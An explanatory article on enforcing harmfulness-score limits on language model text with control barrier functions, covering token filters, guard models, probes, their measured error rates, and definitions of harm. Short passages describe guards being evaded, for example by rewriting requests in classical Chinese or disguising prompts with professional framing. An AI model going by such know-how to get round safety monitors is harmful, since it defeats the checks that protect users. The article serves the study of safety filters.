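# Learned harmfulness scores as safety barriers for language model outputs

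## What it means to put a barrier on a harmfulness score

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write abuse or dangerous instructions as fluently as anything else. One countermeasure is to train a separate model to score how harmful a text is, and to let the language model write only text whose score stays under a limit. Since 2024, several research groups have enforced such limits with control barrier functions, which control engineers developed for cars, robots and aircraft. Under the right conditions, engineers can prove that a machine that starts out safe and obeys such a function stays safe. The research groups hope to achieve some of that certainty for text.

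### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of usually tens of thousands of tokens or more. At each step, the model takes the prefix, which is the prompt plus the answer so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A selection rule then picks one. Greedy selection takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The new token joins the end of the prefix and the process repeats, so that "The kettle" grows into "The kettle is" and then "The kettle is on".

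The model computes the probabilities from the prefix through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a long vector of numbers for the prefix, called the hidden state z, which the next layer takes as input. Hidden states reflect much of what a text is about. They also vary continuously, so an engineer can shift one by a small amount, which isn't possible with tokens because they are discrete.

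*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies control barrier functions to this loop. It treats text generation as a discrete-time dynamical system, meaning a system whose state changes in steps. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each time step adds one token. Predicting the result of an action is easier than it is for a car, because the next state is just the current text with the new token added, so no model of tyres and road is needed.

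### Score, threshold and barrier value

Let r(x) be the harmfulness score, the number that the trained model gives to a text x, higher for more harmful text. Let τ be the threshold, the highest score that the designer allows. The barrier value is the room left under the threshold:

b(x) = τ − r(x)

If scores run from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.5, a text with a score of 0.1 has a barrier value of 0.4, and a text with a score of 0.7 has a barrier value of −0.2. The safe set contains every text with a barrier value of zero or more. "Safe" refers only to this value, so a text in the set could still hurt somebody.

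The same definitions work for hidden states. A model trained to score a hidden state z instead of finished text gives a barrier value b(z), and the safe set is a region in the space of hidden states.

### A car and the vehicle ahead

Control engineers developed barrier functions for machines. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) uses adaptive cruise control as one of its examples. The car must keep a minimum time gap to the vehicle ahead, so the barrier value b is the distance to that vehicle minus the time gap multiplied by the car's own speed. Suppose the time gap is two seconds, the car travels at 20 metres per second, and the vehicle ahead is 60 metres away and holds a steady 15 metres per second. Then b is 60 − 2 × 20, or 20 metres.

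Nothing has gone wrong yet. But the car is closing in by 5 metres every second, and pressing the accelerator would use up b faster still, because a faster car needs a longer gap. The control barrier function condition limits how quickly b may fall:

db/dt ≥ −α·b

Here α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. If α is 0.5 per second, b may fall by up to 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres, by up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres, and not at all when it is zero. Because the permitted rate of fall shrinks with b, b can decay towards zero but cannot pass it. In symbols, b(t) ≥ b(0)·e^(−αt). Engineers call this property forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

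The condition limits the acceleration a that the driver may choose, because b changes at a rate of −5 − 2a. At 60 metres, the condition permits any acceleration up to 2.5 metres per second squared. At 42 metres and the same speeds, b is only 2, and the car must brake at 2 metres per second squared or harder.

Suppose the driver requests an acceleration of 1. At 60 metres, a safety filter leaves the request unchanged. At 42 metres, it replaces the request with the nearest value that satisfies the condition, which is braking at 2. In general, a safety filter changes the proposed action as little as possible so that the constraint holds. It does this by minimising the squared difference between the action taken and the action proposed, subject to the inequality. For the systems that Ames and colleagues consider, the inequality is linear in the action, so this is a quadratic program. With a single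 constraint and no limits on the action, it has a closed-form solution.

Ames and colleagues trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo showed, under mild assumptions, that a system stays inside a region exactly when b is not falling at any point of the region's edge. His result does not specify what the system should do in the interior. Some later methods required that b never fall anywhere, which is too strict because it would stop a driver from using up any of the gap even with a kilometre of empty road ahead. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues relaxed the requirement to the form above, which is loose far from the edge and tight close to it. They combined it with quadratic programs for cruise control and lane keeping. The relaxed condition also helps if noise pushes the system out of the safe set. There b is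 negative, so −α·b is positive and the condition forces b to rise again.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) reports flight tests of a filter, built on control barrier functions, between a human pilot and the controls of a modified F-16. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the jet stayed within its limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre instead of solving a quadratic program, but it follows the same principle of intervening only when the aircraft nears a limit.

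### The condition for tokens

Text has no rate of change in this sense, because nothing lies between one token and the next. The discrete version of the condition compares barrier values before and after a step:

next b ≥ γ · current b

The retention factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the current barrier value that must remain after the next token. *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (2025) credits the discrete form to Agrawal and Sreenath (2017). Notation varies between papers. In *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), γ is the share that the system may lose, so a value of 0.1 there corresponds to 0.9 here.

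Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, prove the guarantee in one line. If every step keeps at least the share γ, then after k steps at least γ^k of the starting value remains, and a positive number multiplied by γ^k never turns negative. For a text that starts at b = 0.4, with γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, the arithmetic comes out like this:

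| Tokens added | Lowest permitted b | Highest permitted harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.140 |
| 5 | 0.236 | 0.264 |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.361 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.451 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.498 |

These are worst cases. A harmless continuation may keep b at 0.4 or raise it, and each new limit then starts from the higher value. Still, the right-hand column shows that the condition slows a text's approach to the threshold but does not keep the text away from it, which the word "barrier" tends to obscure. After fifty tokens, a text with a score of 0.498 is formally as safe as one with a score of zero, yet an error of 0.01 in the score would be enough to put the first text on the wrong side of the threshold. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh et al., 2026) criticizes existing filters for this and proposes one that maintains a fixed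 positive distance.

A plain cut-off, by contrast, stops the model once the text has crossed the threshold. Suppose successive tokens would take the score from 0.1 to 0.3, then to 0.49, then to 0.7. The cut-off does nothing for two steps, then ends the answer in mid-sentence, after the harmful words have been generated. Miyaoka and Inoue reject this design because it intervenes too strongly and wastes the language model's capabilities. A filter with γ at 0.9 would block the first token, since it takes b from 0.4 to 0.2 and the lowest permitted value is 0.36. The model then has to choose another token while the score is still well below the threshold.

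With γ at 0, the discrete condition requires only that the next barrier value not be negative. It then acts as a blocklist, checking each candidate token in advance so that the text never crosses the threshold, but it has no effect until the text is one token away from crossing. With γ at 1, b may never fall, so every token must leave the text at least as harmless as before. Values of γ between 0 and 1 give conditions between these two extremes.

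Intermediate values of γ have their own drawback, because the filter reacts to the size of a drop in b as well as to where the drop ends. With γ at 0.9, it blocks a token that lowers b from 0.6 to 0.5 but allows one that lowers b from 0.4 to 0.37, even though the second token leads to text with a higher harmfulness score. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, defend this caution as a way to exclude tokens that merely give a conversation "a dubious tone".

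### Two premises

Any guarantee of this kind rests on two premises. The barrier value must measure the right thing, and a permitted action must always exist.

For a car, the quantity that matters in a collision is distance, which a good radar sensor can mostly be relied on to measure. No instrument can measure the harm in a text, so a harmfulness score has to come from a trained model. If that model gives 0.1 to instructions for a poison because they are written as a poem, the text lies deep in the safe set, and the filter lets it through even though the theorem still holds. Miyaoka and Inoue assume that their score sorts texts accurately, and *BarrierSteer* (2026), which applies the method to hidden states, offers guarantees only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property. In their later paper, Miyaoka and Inoue also note that the classifier they borrowed was trained on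 whole texts and may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a".

A permitted action does not always exist. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop. If b is simply the distance to the wall, the car has a barrier value of 10 and counts as safe, even though braking cannot prevent a crash. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the constraint set, where nothing bad has happened yet, from a safe set inside it, where some course of action avoids the bad outcome indefinitely. One remedy, described by Ames and colleagues, is to simulate an evasive manoeuvre from each state and use the worst value along the way as b. Without a precaution like this, the filter can reach a state where its quadratic program has no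 solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a known failure when safety constraints conflict with actuator limits.

By definition, b is a control barrier function only if every safe state offers at least one action that satisfies the inequality. Someone has to show this for a trained score; putting the score into the inequality is not enough. Such an action seems more likely to exist for text than for the car near the wall, because a vocabulary is large and a model can often turn to something bland or end its answer, but that is not a proof. The only permitted token may also be one that ruins the sentence. Singh and colleagues prove that their filter always has a permitted correction, but only under stated conditions on the transformer (the type of network behind current language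 models) and on the classifier.

### Where the constraint can act

The meaning of "action" depends on where the designer puts the barrier. Miyaoka and Inoue put it at the next token. Their filter sets the probability of every candidate token that would break the discrete condition to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. The language model needs no retraining, but a second model must supply the score. They tested the filter using a sentiment classifier to keep text positive, so the first demonstration of the method did not measure harm.

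*BarrierSteer* moves the barrier inside the model, where the action is a shift of the hidden state.

A barrier can also span a whole conversation, with each reply as one action, which raises the same problem as the car near the wall. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. "Take a bowl" sounds harmless, but it leads to damage if the child then puts a metal bowl in the microwave. The chatbot could have prevented this by specifying "microwave-safe" when it wrote the reply. To catch this, a filter needs a barrier value that accounts for what the user may do next, not just the words on the screen.

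Finally, a developer can impose the limit during training, as in Safe RLHF, which adds a harmfulness limit to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The limit then shapes the model's parameters, so no filter has to run while the model writes.

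## How a harmfulness score is learned from labelled text

Every barrier on text needs a harmfulness score r(x). To get one, developers collect prompts and answers, label each as harmful or harmless, and train a classifier to predict the label. The classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, which they use as the score.

### Examples and labels

Harmful answers are hard to collect because developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. To build the FineHarm dataset, *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues) took 8,338 harmful and 29,564 harmless answers from an existing collection, then generated more harmful ones with an uncensored model.

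People or existing classifiers can label the training text. ShieldGemma, Google's family of moderation models, relies on 15,000 human-annotated examples, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). Li and colleagues instead labelled their newly generated answers by a majority vote of three existing classifiers. This avoids human annotation, but any mistake that two of the three classifiers share enters the training data as a correct label.

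Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, derives its labels from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model without safety training generated requests and answers for each kind, and each text took its label from the rule used to generate it. The team then added paraphrases and translations of these examples. To change the policy, a developer edits the rules and generates the data again.

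For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two people each spot-checked 128 labelled items from a training set for guard models. One agreed with all 128 labels and the other with 127. Their agreement doesn't show that a wider public would agree, since people differ a good deal about what counts as harm.

### From label to score

Training usually minimises the binary cross-entropy loss. With y = 1 for a harmful text, y = 0 for a harmless one, and p for the classifier's output, the loss is:

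loss = −y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p)

For a harmful text, the loss is 0.11 if the classifier outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the average loss. After training, the harmfulness score r(x) is the classifier's output p.

Because the labels are only yes or no, the score measures how confidently the classifier identifies a text as harmful, not how bad the harm would be. A mild but obvious insult can score higher than a subtly worded poison recipe. This matters more for a barrier than for a cut-off, because the retention factor γ also acts on every value below the threshold.

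Three kinds of model can produce the score. One is a text classifier, a fairly small network that reads text and outputs the probability directly. In a small project, *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) used a classifier based on the ModernBERT network to check a chat model's answers. Each check took about 0.1 seconds, while generating the answer took roughly 7 to 9 seconds. The filter replaced an answer with a stock refusal whenever the exchange scored 0.5 or more, yet the same classifier still counted 90% of the jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round safety training) as successful attacks. The most likely explanation is that the classifier reads the prompt and answer together, so an alarming prompt kept the score high even when a refusal followed. A barrier built on such a score could reach a point where no next token would lower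 the score.

A guard model is itself a language model, fine-tuned to give a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" on a prompt or answer. To turn the verdict into a score, Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared the probabilities of the two verdict tokens:

r(x) = P(unsafe) / (P(safe) + P(unsafe))

Guard models are larger than most text classifiers. The standard version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, and ShieldGemma models range from 2 to 27 billion.

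A linear probe takes as input the hidden state z that the guarded model has already computed, rather than the text. It multiplies each number in z by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum, called a logit, can be any number, and a fixed function maps it to the range from 0 to 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. BarrierSteer trains its hidden-state barriers with a different loss.

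Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired testers tried to extract information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made fairly independent errors, so averaging their logits gave better protection than either alone.

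The table below includes macro F1, a common measure of accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, recall is the share of harmful texts that get flagged, and F1 combines the two. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful texts and the F1 for harmless ones. The figures in the last column come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the three.

| Scorer | Input | Cost | Measured accuracy |
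|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Text, often prompt and answer together | About 0.1 seconds per check (Abdulkadir) | Macro F1 of 96.4% for a ModernBERT trained and tested on FineHarm (Li and colleagues) |
| Guard model | Prompt, answer or both | About 8 billion operations per token at 4 billion parameters (Cunningham and colleagues) | Llama Guard 3 misses 34.5% of harmful items, ShieldGemma 50.2% (Hu) |
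| Linear probe | Hidden states of the guarded model | About 377,000 operations per token (Cunningham and colleagues) | Close to a Haiku-sized classifier on weapons-related attacks (Cunningham and colleagues) |

### Scoring an unfinished answer

Most labels apply to whole answers, but a barrier needs a score after every token, and a classifier trained on whole answers does poorly on fragments. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on whole answers. Its macro F1 was 92.8% on whole answers but fell to 78.6% when they applied it to each growing prefix. On prefixes, it still caught 98% of the harmful answers, but about a third of its alarms were false.

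One remedy is to give every prefix of an answer the label of the whole answer. Sharma and colleagues sum the cross-entropy loss over all prefixes, so the classifier learns to predict after each token whether the whole answer will be harmful.

Copying the labels has a side effect, which Cunningham and colleagues point out. Suppose two training answers open with the same harmless sentence, and only one becomes dangerous. The copied labels for the opening are then 1 and 0, and the loss is smallest at a score of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the barrier value b is zero even though the sentence is harmless. The score is now a rough look-ahead value that predicts whether the text will become dangerous. But its probabilities depend on the mix of training examples, and the guarded model may continue the sentence quite differently.

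Sharma and colleagues also shift gradually during training from using the score at each token to using the highest score so far. This suits a system that stops permanently at the first alarm, but it would suit a barrier less well because a running maximum never falls, so b could never recover after a bad sentence.

Cunningham and colleagues keep the copied labels but weight the tokens unequally. They first average the logits over the last 16 tokens, so that one stray spike does not condemn an answer. They then give each position t a weight that grows exponentially with its averaged logit s:

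weight at t = exp(s at t) / sum of exp(s) over all positions

If four positions have averaged logits of −4, −4, −4 and 3, the last gets 99.7% of the weight. In an answer labelled harmful, the probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, a single confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so training penalizes it heavily.

The averaging might not suit a token-by-token filter. With a window of 16, one new token contributes only a sixteenth of the averaged logit, so candidates that differ greatly in harm could get similar scores when the filter chooses between them.

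### The Streaming Content Monitor

The other remedy is to train on labels for individual tokens as well. Li and colleagues did this with their Streaming Content Monitor, a classifier that follows an answer as the language model writes it.

Nobody had labelled the tokens, so the team used a rule of thumb. A language model marked each sentence as harmful or harmless. In harmful sentences, the team then labelled nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and words such as "of" and "the" as harmless. They had first tried two more sophisticated methods, including asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, but found the results unreasonable. They also discarded every answer whose sentence labels contradicted its overall label. About 29,000 of more than 43,000 answers remained, and roughly a third of the words in the harmful ones are labelled harmful.

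The monitor is a Qwen2.5 model with two outputs. The token scorer rates each token as it arrives. The holistic scorer rates the complete answer from its last token, and the team removes it after training. Its purpose is to teach the shared layers what whole harmful answers look like. The training loss has three parts:

L = w·L_token + (1 − w)·L_whole + v·L_logic

The first two terms are cross-entropy losses for the two scorers, and w and v are fixed weights. The third term penalises contradictions between the scorers. It is L_logic = −log(1 − c + c·m), where c is the holistic score and m is the highest token score. With c at 0.9 and m at 0.1, the answer counts as harmful although no token in it does, and the penalty is 1.66. If m rises to 0.9, the penalty drops to 0.09. The rule works in only one direction. A flagged token in an answer with a low holistic score adds almost no penalty, so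 the token loss has to handle that case.

In use, the monitor stops the answer once k tokens have scored above a threshold. The team used separate validation data to choose k between 1 and 10. Increasing k from 1 to 10 raised precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

The monitor reached a macro F1 of 95.6%, 97.9% and 97.5% at 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On average, it stopped harmful answers after the first 18% of their tokens, and it stopped about half of them within the first 10%.

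These figures are strong, but the test favours the classifier because the test answers also come from FineHarm and share its sources and machine-made labels. The discarded third probably contained many of the ambiguous cases, which would have been the hardest to classify. Stopping at 18% also doesn't show that the classifier predicts harm before it appears, because harmful words are spread fairly evenly through the harmful answers and the user has often read some by that point.

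The monitor adds little delay because it checks one token while the language model computes the next. A filter that compares candidate tokens would lose this advantage because it must score every candidate before one is chosen.

### How accurate guard models are

Guard models tend to score higher in their developers' own tests than in outside tests. *RSafe* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 0.939 on internal English benchmarks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guards on held-out datasets, where the four leading ones scored between 82.8% and 84.9%.

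Hu tested four guards on about 1,200 items from six public benchmarks, half of them harmful. All four raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose language models doing the same job, which flagged 33% of harmless items on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found the same pattern across many domains, with precision well above recall. For a barrier, misses are more dangerous than false alarms because they let harmful text through.

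Some measured errors may be labelling errors in the benchmarks. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives examples of policy violations that existing datasets label as safe. But ShieldGemma's F1 was only 0.056 even on that paper's own human-verified set of attacks.

Guards also disagree with each other. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran three guards on the same answers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. Each guard flagged between 14% and 20% of answers overall, but not the same answers. On fraud and scams, Llama Guard flagged 14.8% and ShieldGemma 0.2%, while on chemical weapons Llama Guard flagged 15.8% and ShieldGemma 33.0%. Replacing one guard with another therefore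 changes the safe set, even if the threshold is adjusted to flag the same share of texts.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* offers one reason for such gaps. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested guards on 32,460 human-annotated samples in 15 categories and concluded that different threats need different decision boundaries, which are hard to fit into a single model.

Guards also do worse on new material. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets correctly but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025). The new prompts were disguised with professional framing, so the drop reflects their difficulty as well as their novelty, and the public prompts may have been in the guard's training data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard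 that the security company Sangfor trained on about 200,000 records and deployed in March 2026. Within three months, the guard had missed content from three harm categories it did not cover, including help with gambling.

There is less evidence on how well guards work across languages. Hu and Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only in English. *Opir* (2026) reports that PolyGuard, a guard trained on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, beat other open models by an average of 5.5% across multilingual benchmarks. This suggests the other models had room to improve outside English, but it does not measure how much accuracy a guard loses from one language to another. Attackers got past Sangfor's guard, which had bilingual training data, by rewriting requests in classical Chinese.

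### Classifiers in deployed systems

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of output classifiers on real traffic. An early prototype by Sharma and colleagues refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which made it unusable. An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The topic also matters, since a version with a broader set of weapons rules had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

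The successor by Cunningham and colleagues applies a linear probe to hidden states. The probe scores every exchange, and the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, go to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system combines the two logits, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran it in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. False refusals would therefore have made up at most 0.05% of queries, and presumably less, since some of the flags were likely correct.

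The paper compares this figure with the earlier 0.38, but its own version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, and two intermediate designs flagged less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The clear gain is in computation, since the final system needs 3.5% of what the older design adds.

All of these systems use simple thresholds, not barrier conditions. Anthropic sets the thresholds by counting refusals. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, calibrated classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The resulting threshold, τ, reflects how many refusals the developer will accept, which is not necessarily the point at which a text becomes harmful.

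## What a number for human safety would have to measure

A harmfulness score is computed from text, but whether that text leads to anyone being harmed depends on who reads it, what they use it for, what they could have found without it and what happens next.

### One table, two readers

Suppose a chatbot writes a table of the lethal doses of common drugs. A nurse uses it to check that a prescription is safe, and a person in a suicidal crisis reads the same table. The correct label is "harmless" in the first case and "harmful" in the second. But r(x) depends only on the text x, so both cases get the same score. Both readers get the table if that score is at or below the threshold τ, and neither does if it is above. Even a better classifier would therefore mislabel one of the two cases, wherever the developer put the threshold.

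More data would not help either. Suppose a developer somehow learned what followed from 1,000 identical requests, and only the 10 from people in crisis led to harm. A classifier trained on those labels would give the table a score of about 0.01, the share of harmful cases. That share would change if the chatbot moved from a hospital's internal network to a public app, even though the table would stay the same.

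Scoring the whole prefix, including what the user wrote, helps when the conversation reveals who is asking, as when a user has just written about wanting to die. But nurses rarely tell a reference tool their profession, and a person in crisis who gets a refusal can start again and claim to be a nurse. As long as both readers can produce the same prefix, the argument applies to prefixes too.

The consequences also depend on circumstances outside the conversation and on what happens later in it. Withholding the table may change little if the person already owns a drug reference, and providing it may do no harm if the chatbot's next reply persuades them to call a friend. A score computed when the table is written can at best average over these possibilities.

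### Failure as a state of the person and the world

Bajcsy and Fisac define failure by what happens to the person. They distinguish human values, which a system should serve as well as it can, from critical needs, which must remain satisfied at all times for the system to count as safe.

The framework tracks three states that change together: the state of the world; the person's internal state, including beliefs and intentions; and the AI system's internal state, which for a chatbot could be the hidden state z computed from the conversation so far. Each reply can change what the person believes and does, and the person's next message changes z, which shapes the next reply. A score for a single text leaves out this feedback loop.

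The failure set contains every combination of world state and human state that violates a critical need, for instance because the person is injured, financially ruined or psychologically harmed. It includes an overdose but not the table of doses, which matters only as a possible step towards one.

A chatbot cannot observe most of these states. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore add an inferred failure set, made up of the internal states z in which the system's own assessment is that a failure may have occurred. The constraint is that z must stay outside this set. A starting state is safe if some way of replying keeps z outside the set for every behaviour that the designer considers plausible. (The methods for computing this come later, under "Scoring where a text or conversation is heading".)

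A lot depends on which user behaviour counts as "plausible". If the designer allows for any behaviour by any user, the nurse may never get her table. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest, for example, excluding reckless behaviour, such as taking a harmful action while aware of the consequences. That seems reasonable for microwaves, but here it would exclude deliberate self-harm, even though readers at risk of it most need protection.

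Their theorem also covers only the inferred failure set. If the chatbot's internal state represents the person in crisis as a nurse, z can stay outside that set while the person comes to harm.

To apply the framework to the table, a developer would need to model how replies change a reader's beliefs and actions, what else the reader has access to, and which needs this particular reader has. Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources for the needs:

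- rules that society sets and developers write down
- common sense extracted from a language model
- direct feedback, such as a user mentioning a severe allergy
- inference from behaviour, such as signs that a topic distresses someone

They describe their evidence for the second source as anecdotal. They gave GPT-4 a conversation about microwaving popcorn, asked whether the user might have been harmed, and got the reply that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. Their question prompted GPT-4 to look for harm, and a filter running on ordinary conversations could not rely on such a prompt.

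The biggest gap is in modeling the person. Engineers who design collision avoidance for aircraft can bound the other aircraft's movements by its thrust and angle of attack. Nobody has comparable bounds for what a reader does after a chatbot's reply. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that language models can simulate users well enough to fill this gap, but they expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Such assurances do not rule out very unlikely catastrophes, such as a suicide after a single reply.

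### Harm as a comparison

A failure set identifies bad states but not whether the chatbot brought them about. The most widely discussed definition in philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account, does address this. It holds that an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula. For an action a with outcome y, and with utility depending only on the outcome, it reads:

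harm(a, y) = Σ P(y′ under a₀, given a and y) · max(0, U(y′) − U(y))

U measures how good an outcome is for the person, and a₀ is a default action chosen for comparison, such as giving no treatment. The sum runs over every outcome y′ that might have followed the default. P is the probability of y′ given what actually happened, and the maximum drops the cases in which the person would have been no better off under the default.

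Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With survival worth 1 and death worth 0, the results are:

| | Patients who survive | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment (default) | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
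| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of those would have survived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. Survival rates alone can't distinguish the two treatments, but most doctors would prefer treatment 1.

The distinction can change decisions. Richens and colleagues scored different doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole by taking each dose's utility and subtracting its harm multiplied by a penalty weight. With a weight of 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. In their model, a lower dose could reduce harm by 90% while reducing the treatment's effect by 2%.

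They also prove a limit on objectives that use only the situation, the action and the outcome. Under mild conditions, for every such objective, some change in how outcomes arise will make maximising it lead to needlessly harmful actions, even with retraining. A harmfulness score uses less information, since it does not include the outcome. The theorem is about maximising an objective, so it does not directly apply to keeping a score under a threshold, but the underlying problem is the same because identical observations can be consistent with different amounts of caused harm.

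A score that followed this definition would need a causal model of the reader, a utility function and a default action. An agent that takes the default action causes no harm by definition. If the default is refusal, refusing the nurse cannot count as harm, even if her patient gets the wrong dose as a result. If the default is whatever an ordinary chatbot would answer, that answer counts as harmless however badly things turn out.

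Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to this feature. A doctor may follow the guidelines and prescribe a drug that sets off a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives zero harm, yet the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Their own definition replaces the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person can expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

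1. The person's outcome has a utility below the default.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They add a stricter notion of harm, which also requires that the alternative would not in fact have turned out even worse.

The word "caused" has a technical meaning here. Under the simple test, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. This test fails when another cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose the person in crisis takes an overdose based on the chatbot's table, but had a drug reference open in another tab and would otherwise have used that. By the simple test, the table made no difference and so did no harm. Beckers and colleagues allow some actual facts to be held fixed, including the fact that the person never used the reference. With that fixed, there would have been no overdose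 without the table, so the table caused it.

The two definitions therefore disagree about a common defence of permissive chatbots, that the information is freely available anyway. Under the basic formula of Richens and colleagues, availability reduces harm. Under the causal definition, it need not. (Richens and colleagues also have a more general formula, restricted to chosen causal paths, which can reproduce the causal verdict. Beckers and colleagues complain that it comes without a rule for choosing the paths.)

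Someone also has to choose a default utility. Beckers and colleagues compare an untipped waiter in the United States, who can expect a tip and so is worse off than he should be, with an untipped waiter in a country where tips are unusual. Whether a refusal harms the nurse likewise depends on whether she is entitled to expect an answer. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly what people disagree about, but for someone training a classifier, the default is another label that somebody must decide.

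Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is intractable for all but simple causal models. Beckers and colleagues concede the intractability but expect practical models to have few variables. That may be true for a car choosing between a fence and a collision, but it seems unlikely for a reader's response to an arbitrary paragraph, especially if a filter must evaluate that response after every token. The theory of causation may not settle the matter either, since *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls a universal mathematical definition of what caused a particular event elusive.

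Measurement is also an obstacle, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the table. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) points out that even a randomised trial shows only the distribution of outcomes in each group, not what outcome each person would have had in the other group. In the paper's invented example of tuberculosis treatments, the trial data are compatible with a drug helping anywhere from half to two-thirds of patients.

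The same example shows that comparing options two at a time by counting the people harmed can rank them in a circle. At least half of patients do at least as well on strong antibiotics as on no treatment, and at least half do at least as well on weak antibiotics as on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. The formula of Richens and colleagues avoids this problem if every option is compared with the same default, because each option then gets a single number.

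Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which never produces a circular ranking and requires only the average outcome in each group. A developer could in principle estimate those averages by randomly varying how a chatbot responds, although the experiment would be indefensible for questions about lethal doses. But by this comparison, treatments 1 and 2 in the earlier table are again equally good.

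### Whose judgement the labels record

Developers avoid all this by having people, or models that imitate them, judge how harmful the text is. The score then measures perceived harmfulness, which varies from person to person.

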